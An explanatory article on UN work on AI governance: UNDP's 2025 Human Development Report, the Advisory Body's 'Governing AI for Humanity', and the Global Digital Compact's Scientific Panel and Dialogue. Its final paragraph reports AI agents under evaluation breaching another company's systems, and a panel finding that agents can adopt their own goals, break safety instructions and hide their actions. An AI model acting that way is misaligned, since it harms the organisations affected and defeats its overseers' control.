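# UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report and the UN's Work on AI Governance

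## What the 2025 Human Development Report says about AI and its governance

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions through which governments, companies and international bodies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United Nations Secretary-General convened a group of expert advisers on the subject in 2023, and UN member states adopted a compact on digital technology in 2024. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency, also worked with individual governments on their readiness for AI. On 6 May 2025, UNDP published its *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), a book-length study that took AI as its theme.

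UNDP has published Human Development Reports since 1990. They are based on the idea that development means wider freedom for people to live lives they have reason to value, and that national income alone is a poor measure of it. The reports therefore use the Human Development Index (HDI), a score from 0 to 1 that combines health, education and income. For 2023, Iceland had the highest score at 0.972 and South Sudan the lowest at 0.388. The world's score was 0.756, below the 0.800 threshold for the "very high" group.

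In the 2025 edition, UNDP projected the smallest annual rise in the Human Development Index since 1990, excluding the crisis years of 2020 and 2021, according to *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The gap between the top and bottom groups of countries had widened for four years. Manufacturing for export, which had lifted many countries out of poverty, offered fewer opportunities. The report presents AI as a possible new way to develop for countries that can no longer rely as much on export manufacturing.

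UNDP's Human Development Report Office wrote the 2025 Report, *A matter of choice*, under its director, Pedro Conceição. In it, Conceição thanks the agency's head for protecting the Office's editorial independence, and a disclaimer states that the findings "do not represent the official position of the UNDP" or of any state on its Executive Board. UNDP's own policy response is separate. An advisory board of 21 people helped with the framing, among them Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Linghan Zhang, who had also served on the Secretary-General's advisory body. The Office notes that it does not mean to implicate the board in the findings. No government has agreed to anything in the report or has to act on it, so the Office could write about companies and states more freely than diplomats can in a text that all of them must accept.

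### The argument from choice

The 2025 Human Development Report argues that AI's effects on people will depend more on decisions about its design and deployment than on what the technology can do. Older software could take over routine tasks, which can be written down as rules, and AI can now take over many that are not routine. But few jobs consist only of tasks that a machine could do. In most work, AI will do some of the same tasks as people and complement them in others, and the report holds that the balance depends on a society's access to AI and how it chooses to use it. On this view, forecasting how many workers AI will replace is the wrong exercise, because the answer depends partly on policies that nobody has yet adopted.

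The Report Office therefore criticizes the public debate: "Headlines fixate on arms races, policymaking on risks." It says both are real but should not be the whole story. It objects to fatalism, because stories of doom and stories of salvation both leave people waiting to see what the technology will do to them. This objection has some force, particularly for poorer countries. They have little influence over how the leading companies build their models, but they can decide what they want from AI in their schools and clinics, and a policy made only of safeguards doesn't help them do that.

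The complaint seems to conflict with a later finding in the same report. In chapter 6, the Office reports that AI safety accounts for only about 2 per cent of AI research and judges that investment in safety falls short of the field's potential importance. Both statements can be true, because ministers may talk a great deal about risks while researchers do little work on them. But a finance ministry that read only the overview could conclude that risk already gets more than its share.

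### Three areas of action

The first of the Office's three areas is a "complementarity economy", in which people and AI have more opportunities to collaborate than to compete. The aim is to use AI to extend what people can do (augmentation) rather than to do the task without them (automation). The Office proposes that governments use taxes and incentives to favour augmentation and discourage what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls "so-so" AI, systems just good enough to replace workers but not good enough to raise productivity much. It regards hasty replacement as a policy failure because workers replaced by such systems lose their wages while the economy gains almost nothing.

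The second area, "innovation with intent", concerns what developers try to achieve. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores. The Report Office objects that many benchmarks pit machines against people, and cites the well-known Humanity's Last Exam as an example. It proposes additional benchmarks that would score AI systems on what they contribute to human wellbeing, opportunity and agency. Developers do try to raise their benchmark scores, so new benchmarks could influence what they build, but a person's agency is hard to score because, unlike an exam question, it has no answer key.

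The Office's optimism about AI in research also relied on at least one weak source, a materials science study reporting that researchers with AI discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. Later in May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the study's author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the study's data.

The third area, "capabilities that count", covers education and health. In schools, the Office recommends using AI to scale up methods already known to work, such as teaching adapted to each pupil, and warns against letting pupils or teachers use it as a crutch. In health care, it recommends using AI where expertise is scarce, to help existing staff do more, on the condition that monitoring for bias is continuous. Side effects in a health service can change over time, so the monitoring has to go on, much as regulators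 keep monitoring a medicine after approving it. A health ministry could write this condition into its rules.

### What people told the survey

The Office commissioned a 19-question survey to find out what people expected from AI. It covered more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, which hold 63 per cent of the world's population, and ran in 36 languages between November 2024 and January 2025. Interviewers mostly telephoned people at random, with web polling in two countries.

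About 20 per cent of respondents had used AI for education, health or work in the previous month. About two-thirds of respondents in low, medium and high HDI countries thought they were likely to do so in the next twelve months, compared with about 46 per cent in very high HDI countries. The Report Office takes this as a sign of strong demand in developing countries. But these figures measure intentions, and people who want to use AI may lack the internet connection or the money to do so. The Office expects the digital divide to be a major barrier.

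On average across countries, 61 per cent of respondents expected AI to augment their jobs and 51 per cent expected it to automate them, with each country weighted equally regardless of size. The most common view, held by nearly four in ten, was that AI would do both. Roughly 22 per cent expected only augmentation and 12 per cent expected only automation.

### Who holds power over AI

After discussing what AI enables people to do, UNDP's *A matter of choice* examines in its fifth chapter the power AI gives some people over others. Older software carried out a programmer's rules, so any power it had belonged to the programmer. According to the report, many AI models operate beyond the effective control of the people who design and deploy them, and in that sense some models themselves have power over people. This is hard to reconcile with the foreword, in which Achim Steiner, then UNDP's Administrator,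 wrote that AI "does not act independently of us". If designers lack effective control, their choices still matter but determine less than the report's title suggests.

The Office considers such power more concerning when a few people exercise it over many, when it has a large effect on someone's property, freedom or life, and when it reaches into many parts of that person's life. When the stakes are high, the Office recommends examining the outcomes, whether the procedure is fair, and who decides. A good outcome does not excuse a decision that nobody can explain or contest. The Office's main example is the recommender system, the software that selects what social media's 5.24 billion users see. Platforms generally tune these systems to keep people engaged, which the Office describes as a lucrative choice.

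The report then examines market concentration along the AI supply chain. Nvidia had a 92 per cent share of 2023 revenue from graphics processors for data centres, the chips on which most AI runs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 per cent of cloud computing revenue in early 2024. ChatGPT received 87 per cent of visits to the AI applications compared. A single company, ASML, effectively controls the supply of equipment for making advanced chips. The market for the models themselves is less concentrated. The Report Office describes intense competition among dozens of laboratories, some of which release their models openly, but warns that the market could tip towards one supplier.

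The consequences differ sharply by country. Only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have access to the computing power they need for complex work, and skilled people tend to leave for richer countries. The Office doubts that competition law, the usual remedy for concentration, will be enough, partly because AI services cross borders and it is often unclear which authority should act. It suggests that countries that cannot afford to build everything themselves pool access to infrastructure, share expertise and agree on common positions, which would also give them more bargaining power.

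### Where countries should act together

The Office puts more weight on continuing dialogue, of the kind the 2024 Global Digital Compact provides for, than on universal rules, which it thinks differences between jurisdictions may make unworkable. It does not propose a single world regulator or a uniform code. To show where coordination would help most, it reproduces Dennis's 2024 ratings of nine policy areas. The ratings reflect four reasons for acting together: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to move to the laxest jurisdiction, uneven capacity to govern, and the need for different countries' rules and systems to fit together.

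| Policy area | Overall case for coordination | Reasons rated high | Reasons rated mixed or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of compute providers | High | All four | None |
| Model evaluations | High | Harm across borders, escape to lax jurisdictions, need for compatibility | Uneven governance (mixed) |
| Risk management protocols | High | Harm across borders, escape to lax jurisdictions, uneven governance | Need for compatibility (mixed) |
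| Incident monitoring | High | Harm across borders, uneven governance, need for compatibility | Escape to lax jurisdictions (mixed) |
| Content provenance | High | Uneven governance, need for compatibility | Harm across borders and escape to lax jurisdictions (both mixed) |
| Data provenance | Mixed | Harm across borders, escape to lax jurisdictions | Need for compatibility (mixed), uneven governance (low) |
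| Chip distribution | Mixed | Uneven governance | Harm across borders and escape to lax jurisdictions (both mixed), need for compatibility (low) |
| Data privacy | Low | None | Harm across borders (mixed), the other three (low) |
| Bias mitigation | Low | None | Uneven governance (mixed), the other three (low) |

Oversight of compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power on which others train and run AI, is the only area rated high on all four grounds. (The Report Office's text calls this "computer-provided oversight", apparently by mistake.) In the overview, the Report Office singles out this area along with content provenance (ways to trace where a text or image came from) and model evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safely). A low rating, as for privacy or bias, means that a country can do much of the work alone, not that the issue is unimportant. The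 ratings are one analysis's judgements, but they are more useful to a negotiator than a general call for cooperation because they also indicate what to leave out.

Most of the five high-rated areas depend on somebody being able to check what a developer has done. In a signed contribution to the 2025 Report, a scientific panel of the International Panel on the Information Environment, an organisation of researchers, proposes a global protocol for AI audits. An auditor would assess a system's development, deployment and operation against technical standards and social norms, including protection from discrimination. The audit could also examine the supply chain for exploited labour or environmental damage. The panel had already surveyed existing audit practice and outlined a protocol that covers the auditor, the object of the audit, the criteria and evidence, the method and what happens afterwards.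 In its contribution, the panel does not say who could compel a company to let the auditors in. Unless someone can, audits will mainly cover companies that agree to them.

### Juan Grigera's critique

Juan Grigera, who studies technological change and development at King's College London, published a critique of the 2025 Report in the journal *Development and Change* in 2026. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises it. Grigera credits the Office with breaking international organisations' habit of treating technology as inevitable. He objects to the word "we", because workers dismissed by an algorithm and civilians in war zones where AI picks targets have no part in the choice. He also found that the Report mentions AI about ten times a page and makes it the grammatical subject about twice a page, but mentions the firms that finance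 and build it only in passing, if at all.

That last charge is too strong for chapter 5. Under a heading about who has the power, the Office names Nvidia, ASML, OpenAI, Oracle and the large cloud companies, and it states that most people have little direct say over algorithms. Grigera's argument uses market shares from that chapter. His charge fits the overview better, which is the part most readers see first. The Office refers there to "powerful firms" and "a handful of voices", names no chipmaker or cloud company, and ends by saying that the future is in our hands.

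The report's remedies are also mild compared with the problems it describes. Grigera wants to trace the money, chips and data back to their owners, and he fears that hopeful talk of choice could steer public and development finance towards the companies that narrow everyone else's options. The Office gives him some grounds for this fear by including Current AI among its model partnerships. Current AI is an initiative for public-interest AI whose backers include Google and the French government. Such a partnership may do good work, but it does little to change who owns the infrastructure.

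His point about augmentation is more serious, because the Office's economic case depends on that word. Some augmentation gives a worker more discretion, as when an architect tests designs with generative software, but much of it takes discretion away. King's Global Affairs gives the example of a council officer who once drafted replies to residents and ends up approving text that a machine wrote. A signed contribution to the 2025 Report, by Uma Rani and Morgan Williams of the International Labour Organization (ILO), provides evidence for the same worry. It describes car factories where electronic instructions and automated vehicles set the pace and sensors let managers trace each mistake to a particular worker. Rani and Williams want workers to negotiate over how such systems operate and how managers measure performance. Survey respondents who expect AI to augment their jobs could have either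 kind of change in mind, so the 61 per cent figure does not prove that people expect better work.

The Report Office uses radiology as its showcase. A decade ago, observers thought AI would make radiologists redundant, but demand for them remains as high as ever, which the Office calls a story of complementarity. Grigera attributes the demand to caps on training places and to staff shortages. Continued demand is consistent with both explanations, so it does not show which is right, and better diagnosis with AI would not by itself show that AI had kept anyone in work. Grigera adds that radiologists report some of the highest burnout in medicine, and that one study found more burnout among those who used AI. He also points out that clinics in poor countries need a scanner, maintenance and trained staff before AI can read any images for cancer screening.

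Grigera and the Office disagree less about productivity than the tone of the critique suggests. Grigera cites a 2026 ILO review that found reliable gains mainly in controlled experiments on well-defined tasks, and no detectable effect yet on whole economies. The Office had reported that AI helped newly hired call-centre workers more than experienced ones, but conceded in a note that nobody knew whether such effects would extend to the whole economy.

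### After publication

The Office described its work as a record of a particular moment, and its account of what AI does poorly has become outdated fastest. In early 2025 it wrote that AI sometimes makes things up and "cannot frame problems, as humans can do". By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had left open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A long proof requires a system to find useful intermediate questions, so the claim that AI "cannot frame problems" now seems too strong. However, people had posed those conjectures, so the proofs do not show that AI can decide which problems are worth solving.

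The Office wrote only that there would always be spaces where humans do better, "however in flux". Its economic argument depends on the stronger claim that those spaces will stay large enough to employ most people. The evidence of early 2025 could not establish that claim, and AI progress since then has made it harder to assume. If it is false, the proposals on taxes and displaced workers matter more, because they would have to achieve much of what the Office expected from complementarity.

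UNDP's next report, *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December 2026 under the title *Thriving Together*, is about people and nature. It introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories, on which the low and very high HDI groups score almost the same, 0.62 and 0.61. The slowdown that framed the 2025 report continued. The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. At the 2025 pace, the world will reach the very high HDI group around 2060 instead of around 2030.

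## The Secretary-General's advisory body and "Governing AI for Humanity"

UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) on 26 October 2023, eighteen months before UNDP published the 2025 Report. He had proposed such a group of experts in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, and its job was to advise on how countries should govern AI together. It had 39 members from 33 countries, whom Guterres chose from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Member states nominated some candidates, and others came through a public call.

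Members served in a personal capacity, but many held powerful posts. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, and officials from the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. It also names Abeba Birhane, an adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The co-chairs were James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI.

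Under its terms of reference, the Advisory Body was to write two reports, the second of which could include detailed recommendations for a new international agency. But it also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect the prerogatives of nations, regions and industry, which left little room for proposals that would bind companies.

The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 set out five principles, including that AI governance should include everyone and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The Advisory Body then held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. It released its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September. The report reflects a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. Neither governments nor the members' employers had approved it.

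The news agency AP reported at the launch that the recommendations would feed into the UN Summit of the Future. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes them as an inspiration for the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted at the summit. The final report came out only three days before the adoption, so any influence on the text probably came through the interim report and the consultations.

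### Three gaps

Governments, companies and international organisations had already adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles on AI, but the Advisory Body judged that these still left gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

To measure representation, "Governing AI for Humanity" checked which of the 193 member states were party to a sample of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none.

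| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |
| Total | 193 | 118 |

The figure of seven countries means little because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven members could have been party to all of them. The figure of 118 is better evidence, since joining any one initiative would have taken a country off that list, but it depends on which initiatives were sampled. The Advisory Body left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. It also did not count a country as involved merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. The 118 countries were therefore missing from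 the main interregional groupings outside the UN, but not necessarily from all AI governance.

Coordination gaps arise where separate efforts are not connected. No global mechanism linked technical standards bodies, international research initiatives or the programmes that build countries' AI capacity. The UN had a similar problem internally. The Advisory Body listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 non-binding documents written specifically about AI.

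The Advisory Body used the term "implementation gaps" to mean that commitments often had no follow-up and that many countries lacked the skilled people, computing power and data to act on them. It reported that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large AI models. In a note, it acknowledged that this is a rough indicator, because most such clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs.

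### The survey of experts

The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy surveyed experts for the Advisory Body between 13 and 25 May 2024. It invited people from its own and the members' networks, and added others by referral, particularly from regions with less of a voice in discussions of AI. In all, 348 experts from 68 countries replied. About half were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others group, which includes the United States. The experts rated how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

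Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. The figure was 78 per cent for damage to information integrity, 75 per cent for states' use of AI in armed conflict, 74 per cent for inequality arising from control over AI, and 72 per cent for malicious use by non-state actors. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about unintended actions by autonomous AI systems or unintended interactions between systems.

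A sample built from contacts and referrals cannot show what AI experts in general believed, and the Advisory Body called the results a snapshot. It put more weight on the differences between groups, arguing that a list of risks drawn up by a narrow set of countries could miss other people's concerns. Women were more worried than men about every harm listed. Experts from outside the Western group rated unintended autonomous actions at 3.28 out of 5, compared with 2.95 among Western experts, so concern about losing control of AI was not confined to the rich countries that host the main laboratories.

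### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body's first recommendation was an international scientific panel to address gaps in representation and coordination. Its 30 to 50 volunteer experts would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on how AI could help meet the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets for 2030), and extra reports when new risks emerged. One model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses existing research for governments. The General Assembly established a scientific panel in August 2025 (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*).

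The second proposal, a policy dialogue, addressed the same two gaps. Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. One meeting might focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Participants would compare ways of governing AI and discuss the panel's reports. States could also choose to share information about serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond.

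An AI standards exchange was aimed mainly at coordination. The number of AI standards from the main international standards organisations had risen from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, but terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definitions. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps, but it would not write standards itself.

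The Advisory Body proposed a capacity development network to address gaps in coordination and implementation. The network would link UN-affiliated training centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region, that would train public officials and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computing power, data and places to test AI systems. A global fund for AI would help pay for the network and for shared computing resources, data sets and testing tools. One possible use was to train small and medium-sized models that could advise farmers in their own language.

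The Advisory Body's second survey supports this emphasis on capacity. In August 2024, the envoy's office asked around 120 experts about AI's possible benefits. About 70 of them, who knew poorer countries well, rated 13 barriers to using AI for growth and development there. Poor infrastructure and a lack of computing power rated highest, at 4.46 and 4.44 out of 5. The lack of international governance and standards, the report's own subject, came last at 3.71. These ratings suggest that the fund and the network mattered most for these countries.

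They were also likely to be the hardest to fund. The Advisory Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind, which was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. It wanted both governments and companies to contribute. But the UN's existing Joint SDG Fund, which supports work on the Sustainable Development Goals, had received only $83,155 from the private sector since 2017.

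The sixth recommendation is a global AI data framework. It would set common definitions and principles for AI training data, and standards for recording where the data came from. It would also promote data trusts, in which trustees control access on behalf of the people who supply the data. The framework would help coordinate countries' rules and ease the shortage of usable data. It would create no new data rights, and the Advisory Body thought model contracts could serve instead of binding law.

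Finally, a small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six proposals, advise the Secretary-General and coordinate the UN's own work on AI. It would report directly to him and draw some of its staff from other UN agencies. The Advisory Body expected the office to address coordination gaps at lower cost than setting up a separate organisation for each proposal.

None of the seven recommendations would require a company to do anything. The Advisory Body had complained that compliance with existing AI principles rests on "voluntarism", yet its own recommendations depend on governments and companies choosing to take part. They also leave out weapons, although states' use of AI in armed conflict was among the experts' greatest worries. In a separate passage, the Advisory Body urged governments to follow up on the call to complete negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty by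 2026.

### The agency it did not recommend

The Advisory Body decided not to recommend an international AI agency for the time being, although its terms of reference had invited proposals for one and some of those consulted wanted an institution with "muscle and teeth". It concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. People who commented on the interim report had also pointed out that an agency would need treaty obligations to enforce before it could use such powers.

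The Advisory Body also doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build, difficult to hide, and require specific materials, much of which states control. AI is harder to define, companies as well as states hold its most powerful capabilities, and the Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor difficult to hide. These differences are a good reason not to copy nuclear inspections, but other kinds of monitoring might still work. The report describes other models, such as civil aviation, where states can refuse market access to those that do not meet agreed safety standards.

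The Advisory Body named developments that could justify reconsidering an agency, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". It acknowledged that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late, and suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question. But it did not define what evidence would show that these thresholds had been reached, so governments could disagree about when to discuss an agency as well as whether to create one.

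### Criticism and replies

Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) welcomed the Advisory Body's work as a useful opportunity for the UN to lead coordination in a fragmented field. The organisation had supported members' work throughout the process, so its approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that efforts to consolidate international AI governance are premature, and that many decentralised efforts can adapt better to a complex and fast-moving technology. The Advisory Body anticipated part of this argument. It wanted to connect existing initiatives without replacing them, and called global governance of all aspects of AI "impossible and undesirable". The objection applies more strongly to its hope that a standards exchange could serve as a clearing house for standards that apply globally. But a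 decentralised network does little for countries that belong to none of its parts, and the Advisory Body counted 118 countries outside the initiatives it examined.

Respondents to the interim report had complained more specifically that it did not adequately explain how companies' practices in collecting, using and concealing training data threaten rights and concentrate economic power. The proposed data framework would partly address this by giving developers common standards for disclosing where data came from, but companies could ignore the standards unless a government wrote them into law.

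### Links to the 2025 Human Development Report

The two reports had little overlap in personnel. Two of the Advisory Body's 39 members, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Linghan Zhang, also advised on the Human Development Report, and neither was a co-chair or rapporteur of the Body. In UNDP's *2025 HDR Acknowledgments* (2025), the Report Office also thanks Mehdi Snene, from the office of the Secretary-General's digital envoy.

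The two reports address some of the same questions. In the Advisory Body's August survey, 46 per cent of experts thought AI was likely to have a major positive impact on the Sustainable Development Goals in richer countries within three years, but only 21 per cent thought so for poorer ones. UNDP's survey found that people in less developed countries were more likely than those in more developed ones to expect to use AI within a year. Both expectations could prove right, because people can start using AI long before it improves a country's schools or clinics.

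Both groups favoured continuing dialogue and shared resources, and neither proposed a world regulator. They differ more on computing power. Oversight of compute providers has the strongest case for international coordination in the ratings that the Report Office reproduced. The Advisory Body treated computing power mainly as something that poorer countries lack. Its recommendations would help those countries share it, but would not establish oversight of the companies that supply it.

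## The Global Digital Compact and the bodies it created

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation that the General Assembly passed as resolution 79/1. The Compact commits governments politically but not legally, so a state that ignores it faces no penalty. But it has an authority that the 2025 Report and "Governing AI for Humanity" lack, because governments negotiated it.

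The Compact's five objectives are to close digital divides, spread the benefits of the digital economy, keep the online world open, safe and respectful of human rights, improve the governance of data, and strengthen the international governance of AI. In paragraph 55, governments promise to assess where AI is heading, make their approaches to governing it more compatible, build capacity in developing countries, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. These aims have no targets or deadlines. Paragraph 56 commits governments to create two bodies within the UN, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue).

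### What became of the seven recommendations

In the negotiations, governments agreed to recognisable versions of the Advisory Body's proposals for a panel and a dialogue. For most of its other proposals, they agreed only to encourage cooperation or to ask the Secretary-General for ideas.

| Advisory Body's proposal | What the Compact provides | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A panel within the UN (paragraph 56) | Adopted |
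| Policy dialogue | A dialogue within the UN (paragraph 56) | Adopted in weaker form, with one meeting a year instead of two |
| Standards exchange | A call for standards organisations to collaborate (paragraph 58) | Weakened |
| Capacity development network | Encouragement for partnerships and use of existing UN mechanisms (paragraphs 60 to 62) | Weakened, then partly revived by the Secretary-General |
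| Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options (paragraph 63) | Deferred |
| Global AI data framework | Support for representative, high-quality data sets (paragraph 62) | Dropped as a framework for AI training data |
| AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's digital work (paragraph 72) | Adopted with a wider remit, as the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

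The fund has the most documentation. Governments asked the Secretary-General for financing options that took the Advisory Body's proposal into account, and he responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). The options were meant to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The United Nations marks this milestone as completed on its tracker for the Compact, but the milestone was only to submit the report.

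In a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund. If he meant a one-time total, it would cover three to about eight and a half years of the need that the Advisory Body had estimated. In July the Scientific Panel still described the fund as a proposal by the Secretary-General.

Guterres also said in New Delhi that member states had responded to his call for a global AI capacity-building network, which resembles the Advisory Body's fourth proposal. Exchanging expertise through a network costs much less than shared computing power, which the Advisory Body had wanted the fund to help pay for.

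The Compact kept little of the substance of the proposals on standards and data. It has no register of definitions and no forum for debating the quality of standards. Its support for data sets in developing countries may ease a shortage, but it doesn't give developers a common way to record where their training data came from. A UN working group took up data governance in general under a separate objective of the Compact.

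### Resolution 79/325

The Compact left the membership and working methods of the two new bodies to later negotiations, which Spain and Costa Rica led. The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The Panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

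The Panel's task is to assess existing research in an annual report, and in thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments which laws to pass. The resolution gives the Panel no right to inspect a company's models or demand test results, so it depends on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish.

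The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society take part, and the co-chairs of each meeting write a summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that governments do not negotiate this summary, which reduces its political weight. But without negotiation, a single government cannot hold up the text by objecting to a sentence.

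The second Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Compact. A July 2025 draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, had provided for negotiations on a declaration that companies and other groups could also endorse. In the final version, governments replaced the negotiations with consultations and removed the word "declaration".

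Neither body may deal with military AI, which was one of the main worries of the experts in the Advisory Body's risk survey. The exclusion also affects subjects that are only partly military. For example, the Panel considers the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain.

### The secretariat and UNDP's role

Four UN bodies form the Dialogue's joint secretariat: the ITU, UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the Secretary-General's executive office. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies also coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO.

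Rivalry within the UN helps explain this arrangement. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN entities compete over mandates as donor money shrinks. Governments did not want to leave the secretariat to the digital office alone, and they wanted UN staff to help with administration without influencing what the Panel wrote.

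UNDP is not part of the secretariat of either the Panel or the Dialogue. The Panel's staff list includes people from the UN's industrial development organisation, human rights office, university and peace operations department, but not from UNDP. The Compact names UNDP among the agencies that contribute to digital cooperation and invites it to support implementation within its existing mandate. Resolution 79/325 encourages all UN programmes to take the work of the Panel and the Dialogue into account when they help countries build AI capacity. UNDP's role is therefore to help countries apply the results. It has no formal role in choosing what the Panel studies or what the Dialogue discusses.

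### The Panel's first reports and the Geneva Dialogue

The General Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members first met on 3 March. Their elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, the Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July.

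The Panel warns above all that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may receive it too late to act well. This is partly because companies largely design the tests of their own systems, and officials mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The Panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use, few of which include a way to measure whether they work.

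The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites evidence directly relevant to the 2025 Report's argument that AI's effects depend on people's choices. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish research found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure covers one age group, and the two studies may differ in method as well as in country.

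The Panel is less careful with another figure. It repeats a statement by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The number matches the Advisory Body's count, but that count covered only seven selected initiatives.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Both country counts fall short of the 193 member states that could attend, although Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the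 first international AI forum to bring all of them to the same table.

Attendance was still much wider than at earlier AI meetings. If the 163 countries were all UN members, at least 88 of the Advisory Body's 118 countries took part. Participants discussed AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safety and compatible rules, and human rights and oversight. In their September summary, the co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. They also noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

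On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents, particularly as agents become more capable. The Panel finds that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

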